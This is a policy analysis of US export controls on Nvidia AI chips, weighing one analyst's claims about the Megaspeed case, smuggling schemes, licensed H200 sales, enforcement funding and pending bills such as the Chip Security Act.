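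Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. McGuire thinks one of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US trade blacklist. Aivres could buy the chips without a licence because it was in the United States. Burnham had complained about this gap in March.

If Megaspeed was a front for a Chinese parent, its suppliers needed licences even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. If anyone sent the chips on to China, that was smuggling, whoever owned the company. Megaspeed may instead have been a lawful rental business with a large Chinese customer. Croucher (2026) reports in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* that Megaspeed denies its chips reached China.

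*Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, describes an inquiry that police and customs officers opened in February 2025 into possible false declarations about purchases of servers. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone somewhere else. They asked Super Micro for information and say they got little, even after asking the US authorities for help. In February 2026 they concluded that they could not show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, and they barred her from returning to Singapore. The inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continues under Singaporean law. Singapore does not enforce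 other countries' export controls, so a finding in Megaspeed's favour would not settle whether anyone broke American rules.

BIS inspected Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, with the company's consent. Croucher, citing Bloomberg, writes that Nvidia's general counsel later called the Commerce official in charge of export controls to ask about the investigation. In late November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and several affiliates to the Entity List, so selling them sensitive goods now requires a licence. Deutscher (2026) writes in *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions* that trade experts noticed the listing lacked a usual clause extending the restrictions to weaker graphics cards and memory.

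Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that members of the House questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later, Huang wrote in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". He told senators that he had probably learned around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China, and that he could not answer for where his customers resold them. Senators asked repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire calls the answers evasive, and the number is still not public.

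Congress is also asking about Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang (no relation) because reports have linked her to Chinese intelligence. The Justice Department said in November that it had not concluded she was a spy. Jensen Huang testified that he never gave her confidential information.

Burnham does not appear to have commented on Megaspeed. His latest article on chip sales is from July 2026, when the case had drawn much less attention.

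### The H20 and the H200

Burnham objects to licensed sales for a different reason, namely that buyers get the chips with the US government's approval. In July 2025 he and Kershner argued that the H20 would help China put AI to military use while its own chip industry caught up. His technical argument, in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *How Trump’s China Chips Gambit Could Backfire*, was that the H20 is "the exact type of chip that is used for inference". A White House spokesman replied in the same article that Chinese companies already made competing chips and that the H20 still needed a licence.

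In December 2025 Burnham called the H200 sale "an even graver error". He does not name the measure behind his claim that the chip is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, but the published specifications allow a comparison:

| Chip | Computing speed (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 |
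| H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 |

The H200 is about 6.7 times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic, but it has only about one and a half times the memory, which it reads 1.2 times as fast. Arithmetic speed matters most for training. Inference depends more on memory, so the gap between the two chips there is much smaller than "six times". This puts Burnham's two arguments in slight tension. If the H20 is dangerous because it is good at inference, the H200's main addition is the ability to train models.

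Burnham also called the H200 "far superior" to Chinese chips. The White House had apparently compared whole systems instead. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a report that officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as good as an Nvidia system built on Blackwells. The committee replied that Huawei achieves this by linking increasing numbers of its weaker chips. So Burnham is right about single chips, but the officials may have been right about the systems. The dispute is then about whether Huawei can make and power enough chips.

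In February 2026 a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May, Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy them, reportedly including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had started but were "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld reported. The public has no exact figure, because Commerce gave Congress its list of applications in confidence.

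Kessler was comparing shipments with licences that Legis1, which covers Congress, values at roughly $10 billion. At around $28,000 a chip, the price implied by the Houston smuggling case, that would buy some 350,000 H200s, more than half of Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled through 2025. The H200 may well cost more, which would lower the number. Still, if buyers use most of the licences, legal sales could rival smuggling as a source of computing power.

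Burnham replied to Kessler that even a few chips matter, since "each chip may be used directly by the Chinese military". This is a weak argument about scale, because a few hundred H200s cannot train a leading model. His questions about safeguards are better. Kessler said buyers had to accept inspections, but Burnham notes that Kessler didn't say whether any had taken place. Burnham also points out that the Pentagon had named Alibaba a Chinese military company in June. Reuters had reported that Commerce was holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies flagged as security risks, which left them eligible to apply.

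### Military buyers

The best evidence that the Chinese military (the PLA) wants these chips is its own purchasing records. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 military and government records for the data company WireScreen. They show the PLA acquiring A100s, H100s, A800s and H800s years after the controls began, through a network of 374 companies and institutions. More than 540 of the records name specific chip models, according to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

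Burnham relied on the New York Times' account of this research. Tom's Hardware, summarising the same account, describes some 500 cases in which military units "tried to get their hands on" Nvidia hardware, including units that simulate nuclear explosions and plan cyberattacks. These attempts may not have succeeded, and the records start in 2019, three years before the controls. In 2025, Reuters similarly could not tell whether the chips in PLA documents came from stocks bought before the restrictions.

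The records also don't prove the point Burnham uses them to make in the June brief. He presents them alongside the gap in the headquarters rule and finds "clear evidence" that firms tied to the military gained computing power they could not have bought at home. But the gap concerned sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, especially of Blackwells. The chips Costello lists are older models that reached military buyers through suppliers and intermediaries, and nothing in the records connects them to the gap.

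Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, found that Northwestern Polytechnical University, a military-linked institution that Washington blacklisted in 2001, bought two H200s in October 2026. The university paid a local supplier about $123,000 for the pair, according to a summary of the story that lasereye (2026) reposted on an internet forum as *Chinese university on US blacklist bought Nvidia H200 AI chips*. It also signed five contracts with Chinese companies to rent computing power from H200s and other advanced Nvidia chips. The two H200s may have been smuggled, or a licensed buyer may have resold them in breach of the licence conditions. Either way, the controls failed to keep them from a blacklisted university, though two chips provide very little computing power.

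The PLA can also benefit from American chips without buying them. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, Georgetown University researchers examined thousands of the PLA's AI-related purchasing documents and found it buying models trained on American chips. This supports Burnham's objection to licensed sales better than the small hardware purchases do. The H200 licences bar military users from the chips, but it is much less clear that they would stop a company such as Alibaba from training a model on them and selling the model to the PLA.

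## Burnham's remedies and the objections to them

Burnham discusses remedies in only a few sentences at the end of each article, without draft wording or cost estimates. The clearest lists are in two pieces from spring 2026. In the Foundation for Defense of Democracies brief of 20 March, he asked Congress to work with the Commerce Department to limit Chinese firms' access to American AI chips "regardless of their location". He also wanted stronger laws on due diligence (the checks a seller makes on a customer). Finally, he wanted more money for BIS, which was reportedly short of staff, so that it could work more closely with the FBI.

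The CyberScoop op-ed of 15 April repeats the calls for customer checks, money and agents. It adds that Washington should not drop prosecutions to win trade concessions from Beijing, which Trump was about to visit. The op-ed gives no example of a dropped case, but the worry has some basis. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, writes that the administration secured Chinese rare earths partly by suspending an expansion of its export controls. Suspending a regulation is very different from abandoning a criminal trial, but smugglers would have less reason to fear arrest if they thought a trade deal might free them.

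The limit on Chinese firms "regardless of their location" is the most ambitious of these proposals. The headquarters rule already covers such firms abroad, so the proposal would mainly change what they can buy inside the United States. BIS has no authority over those purchases, as Tan explains, so Congress would have to restrict domestic sales according to who owns the buyer. Burnham doesn't say whether he wants a ban or a licence requirement, or how much Chinese ownership would trigger it.

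### The Florida purchase, step by step

The Florida case, whose facts are still allegations, shows what the remedies might do at each stage of a purchase.

Janford Realtor obtained its chips through Brian Raymond's electronics distributor in Alabama. Customer checks would be most effective at this stage. A property company would have struggled to explain why it needed 400 A100s, or where it would house and power them. But prosecutors allege that Raymond was part of the scheme, and a seller who is involved can approve the buyer anyway. The law would therefore have to make Nvidia or the server maker check the final customer as well. The smugglers could have responded by buying a company with a real server room, or by splitting the order among several firms. Burnham's limit on Chinese firms would probably not have applied to Janford, a Florida company with no declared Chinese parent.

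The money came from China, $3.89 million of it by wire. An honest seller might have seen only that Janford paid its bills, while the bank could see where Janford's funds came from. If BIS and the FBI had shared what they could find out, they might have noticed that Janford, a property firm, was receiving millions from China while buying controlled chips. But the smugglers could have sent the money through a company in a third country first, which would have added some fees and delay.

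The smugglers sent the A100s through Malaysia and Thailand. At the time, a genuine buyer in either country could receive the chips without a licence, so they needed only false paperwork. With more staff, BIS could have visited the buyers named on the forms. Agents stopped Janford's later shipments, so enforcement can work at this stage once investigators know whom to watch. Since November 2026, chips going to either country have needed a licence unless the buyer has an American parent. Janford, an American company, might have tried to use that exception through a subsidiary, or the smugglers could have chosen another country.

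Once the chips were in China, American agents could no longer seize them. A location check might have shown where the first batch had gone and exposed Janford before it sent the next, but only if the chips had the feature and their new owner connected them to the internet. Prosecution comes after the smuggling, so keeping it out of trade talks would not have recovered the A100s, though it might deter the next smuggler.

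### $122 million against $2.5 billion

Burnham's op-ed argues that enforcement is underfunded by comparing the $122 million the federal government spent on policing export controls in 2025 with the $2.5 billion Super Micro case, a ratio of about 20 to one. But the $2.5 billion covers two years of purchases, so the yearly ratio is nearer ten to one. Counting only the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China in spring 2025 lowers it to about four to one.

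The spending figure is also hard to interpret. It covers the policing of all controlled goods, so the share spent on AI chips must be smaller, which helps Burnham's case. It is unclear from the op-ed whether the figure includes the work of the FBI and prosecutors. Investigators also caught the Super Micro scheme with their existing funding.

The comparison does show that smugglers handle enough money to pay for front companies, warehouses and dummy servers, but not how many more chips a larger budget would stop, which is what Congress needs to know. At $28,000 each, roughly the price in the Houston case, $122 million would buy about 4,400 H100s. If doubling the budget stopped that many extra chips a year, the government would be paying about the market price to keep each one out of China. Stopping 4,400 chips looks like a modest target, since it is less than one per cent of Epoch AI's median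 estimate for everything smuggled through 2025, but nobody has shown that the extra money would achieve it.

More money for BIS is nevertheless the proposal with the widest support. Tan cites GAO assessments that checking hardware exports already strains the agency's resources. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank sceptical of tracking chips, recommends more BIS staff, officers posted to transshipment hubs and better supply-chain analysis. However, extra agents would not have changed the decisions of BIS's leaders, such as letting data centres keep chips that Chinese subsidiaries should not have had.

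### What Washington has done

Political pressure for new controls rose sharply in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with Alice Huang. The board reinstated him 11 days later, but bills to impose the controls kept advancing. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Korea Times, 2026) listed four that lawmakers were pressing colleagues to pass. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed to attach three of the four, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three have good prospects, but none was law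 on 5 December.

| Measure | Main effect | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS rule on remote access | Licences for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November; open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Power for BIS to control the rental itself | Passed the House on 12 January; not passed by the Senate |
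| Chip Security Act | Location checks or audits for exported AI chips | Cleared to join the defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | No Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months; 30 days for Congress to block other licences | Cleared to join the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines in China | Cleared to join the defence bill |

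None of Burnham's five remedies would stop a Chinese-owned company from buying chips in California and keeping them there, the gap he complained about in March. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

The Remote Access Security Act would come closest to closing that gap. The November rule controls the supply of chips to a data centre, while the Act would cover a foreign person's use of a controlled chip over a network, including a chip in the United States. It would not ban any rentals by itself. Baker McKenzie note that the Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Dave McCormick, the Act's Senate sponsor, also supports the remote access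 language in the AI Overwatch Act, so part of the proposal may become law through the defence bill.

FDD Action, an advocacy group affiliated with FDD, endorsed the Remote Access Security Act in June 2026. The endorsement is the group's own and does not mention Burnham. In *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the group writes that BIS has no authority to require a licence when someone trains a model on controlled chips remotely. Tan had already explained that BIS could restrict foreign data centres by attaching conditions to chip exports, and the November rule works in a similar way. The group's claim is stronger for data centres in the United States.

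BIS issued the rule, but its announcement credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it (BIS, 2026). The rule counts the total computing power that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides to Chinese customers. According to Morrison Foerster, it also applies when an operator switches existing chips to Chinese customers. Two deals that Tan describes would be far above the limit: 2,300 Blackwells that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used in Indonesia, and 15,000 B200s that Tencent arranged to rent from a Japanese cloud company. A Chinese developer could still spread its work across unconnected data centres and rent through shell companies.

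Tan also gives reasons for not restricting cloud access, or for waiting to do so. American agencies may learn about Chinese developers by watching them use American cloud services. Washington can use this leverage only once, and Beijing could retaliate by cutting off rare earths, as it did in 2025. Data centres in Southeast Asia might turn to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork, although China has few to spare now. Tan adds that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adjust an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. That argument is harder to make about Tencent's 15,000 chips, and Washington has already used much of its leverage by issuing the November rule.

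The rule may also help withdraw chips that Chinese companies should not have had. Data centres already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threatens the data centres' future supply but does not require them to give up the chips they have. A direct order to return chips would be hard to enforce in Malaysia, and operators could point out that BIS told them in May they could keep using the hardware. Commercial pressure may work faster. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have suspended loans for related projects. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, which will hurt lawful customers too.

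### Tracking chips and controlling machines

The Chip Security Act targets diversion after a sale, the problem in all the large smuggling cases. One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server in a known place sends a message, and the chip signs and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is near the server. CSIS reports estimates of under $1 million for the software update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of servers.

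Critics quoted by CSIS say that smugglers could fool such checks by adding delays or using VPNs, which disguise an internet address. This objection is weak against a well-designed timed check, because both tricks slow the reply and so can only make a chip seem farther away. A chip that doesn't reply is harder to judge, because many data centres stay off the internet for security and large cloud companies don't run all their chips at once. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, since a Chinese military contractor may be using a chip in Singapore.

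In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), but they put nothing in writing. On 30 November, however, Nvidia announced that it would require many of its cloud customers outside the United States to use software that can track processors for government audits, which makes it difficult to argue that tracking is infeasible.

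The bill's wording may matter more than the technology. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives Commerce up to a year to impose a security mechanism and lets it choose "periodic on-site audits" instead of location checks. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects that nothing in the bill requires the audits to be unannounced. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case support this objection. A location check would be harder to fool with dummies, because they have no working chip to answer a timed message.

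The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Negotiators replaced a complete ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission. ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that in July Beijing condemned the plan to put three such measures into the defence bill. Restricting these machines would slow China's efforts to replace Nvidia, but it would do nothing to stop smuggling and could encourage it, because scarcer Chinese chips make foreign ones more valuable.

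Congress has also begun an inquiry that could fill some of the gaps in the evidence. Faisal's news site reported that the Senate had voted to subpoena Howard Lutnick if he skips a hearing on 17 December about Nvidia chips in China. Senators could use the hearing to ask how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought abroad, a number that neither Commerce nor Nvidia has published.

### Whether leaky controls are worth having

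Some critics doubt that the benefits of tighter controls outweigh the harms, even if Washington can enforce them. In *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Castro (2026) argues that broad restrictions would weaken American chip companies and help Beijing, which already wants its own firms to buy Chinese chips. Castro fears that the Remote Access Security Act would burden legitimate cloud services, and that the AI Overwatch Act would expose even lawful sales to politics. He prefers targeted enforcement, which is close to what Burnham wants from BIS and the FBI, but the two differ over new limits on who may buy chips.

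The scandal around Huang, not export controls, caused the largest cost Castro cites, the hundreds of billions of dollars wiped off share prices. Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China, so a ban on Blackwell sales there would cost it little for now. The objection is stronger in Southeast Asia, where the new rules affect customers with no connection to China.

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London institute Chatham House, makes a different objection, that controls on hardware alone will not hold China back because developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and design, as DeepSeek did. Chatham House would add limits on the computing power used for training and checks on who reaches advanced models through the cloud. Better methods offset the controls less than this suggests, because American developers can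 use the same methods on many more chips. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls leave Chinese companies with less computing power. Its case for checking cloud users is a fair criticism of Burnham, who barely discusses renting computing power.

Burnham's institute, FDD, disputes the claim that leaks make the controls useless. Its *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) argues that a black market shows the controls are working, because buyers would not otherwise pay more for chips without warranties or updates. It says smuggled chips arrive in "small, irregular batches", which makes large systems hard to build and slows training. On this view, the controls only need to raise costs and cause delay, not stop every chip.

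The cases Burnham cites count against part of that answer. Half a billion dollars of servers in about three weeks is more than a small batch, and the alleged Super Micro scheme ran for more than a year. Nanos and colleagues put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, enough power for roughly a million H100s with their servers and cooling. They cite trade statistics in which the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of the gap arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, and the figures include ordinary servers. But servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contain AI chips.

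FDD's more modest claim, that smuggling makes chips expensive, is better supported. The military-linked university that bought two H200s in October 2026 paid about $61,500 for each, more than twice the price of an H100 in the Houston case. The H200 is the better chip and the order was tiny, so the comparison is only a rough indication of the markup. Prices for large orders would be a better test. If Chinese buyers could get thousands of smuggled chips for little more than American companies pay, the controls would add very little to their costs.
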